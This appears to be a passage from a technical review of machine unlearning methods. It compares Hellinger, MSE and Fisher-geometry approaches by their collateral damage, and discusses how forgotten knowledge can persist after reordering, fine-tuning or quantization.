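After training to remove Salvador Dalí's style, an image classifier still recognised the style in 7% of images from the MSE version and 10% from the Hellinger version. The Hellinger version did less damage to other subjects. The classifier recognised Snoopy in 100% of its Snoopy images, compared with 67% for MSE, and Grumpy Cat in 100% of its Grumpy Cat images, compared with 73% for MSE.

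Other results were less clear. When the researchers removed Grumpy Cat instead, the Hellinger version again preserved other subjects better, but it left the cat recognisable in 70% of images, compared with 53% for MSE. In a test on Van Gogh's style with a different model, it had the same recognition rates as an established MSE method for both removed and preserved concepts. For nudity, its failure rate was lower than that method's on ordinary prompts (6.3% versus 12.0%) but higher on one set of adversarial prompts (15.7% versus 6.3%).

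Novello and colleagues attribute the better preservation to smaller, more cautious updates. Tuning the MSE method's learning rate until both methods removed the target equally well would show how much of the advantage remains. The experiments use Hellinger to produce the intended change, so they don't test it as a measure of collateral damage.

If the squared Hellinger distance were used as a penalty on retained data, its levelling off could even be a disadvantage. The gradient of KL(p||q) with respect to the logits of q is q − p, which stays large when unlearning has badly damaged an output. The gradient of the squared Hellinger distance shrinks towards zero as the overlap between p and q disappears, so training would do little to repair the worst damage.

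### Fisher geometry in editing and fine-tuning

Picozzi's experiments on editing facts and fine-tuning weights are the closest evidence that Fisher geometry could reduce collateral damage in unlearning. He edited 30 facts in GPT-2 by changing activations, computing each edit once and using a fixed rule to select which prompts received it. He compared geometry-based edits with Euclidean ones, and required both to raise the log-odds of the new answer by 5, enough to take a probability from 1% to 60%. Both succeeded on all 30 facts.

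The Euclidean edits caused 10.57 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens, with a 95% interval of 8.52 to 13.37. The target change was much larger than in his tests of steering paths, so the advantage can hold well beyond tiny steps. However, the comparison is with a Euclidean version of the same method, not with an established unlearning method. Replacing an answer is also easier than removing all of a model's knowledge of a subject.

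In the fine-tuning results, the geometry-based method's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. In a model with 410 million parameters, the Adam optimiser caused 60 to 250 times as much off-target change as the geometry-based method for the same target change. In the 70-million-parameter test described earlier, the comparison was with AdamW, a variant of Adam, plus a tuned KL penalty, and the ratio was only 1.57, with an interval of 1.14 to 1.98.

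The two tests used different models and settings, which may account for some of the difference between their results. The difference still fits the theory, because a KL penalty on retained data already contains the same local geometry. Unlearning methods that use such a penalty may therefore gain much less from a Fisher-based update than methods without the penalty.

### Knowledge that the outputs don't reveal

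A small output distance doesn't show that knowledge has left the weights. TOFU's keyword filter, an extreme case, changes what users see without altering the model. Khan and colleagues found a less obvious case by changing the order of the answer options. They first trained models on several orderings of each question's options, so that the models would learn the content and not just the letter of the right answer. They then unlearned the forget set using the original order.

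On one dataset, the unlearned models got some forgotten questions wrong in the original order but right in every other order. These made up 25% of the forgotten questions they got wrong in the original order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Measuring an output distance only on the original order would have missed this. On the other dataset the rates were 9% and 7%, so the effect does not hold for every dataset.

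A distance measured on the reordered questions could have detected the remaining knowledge, but researchers can't test every way of asking. Khan and colleagues also cite studies in which apparently forgotten information returned after further fine-tuning or after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Both change the weights, so no distance computed from the unlearned model's outputs can rule this out. To test for it, researchers need to fine-tune or quantize the unlearned model and measure its answers again, preferably alongside a retrained model given the same treatment.
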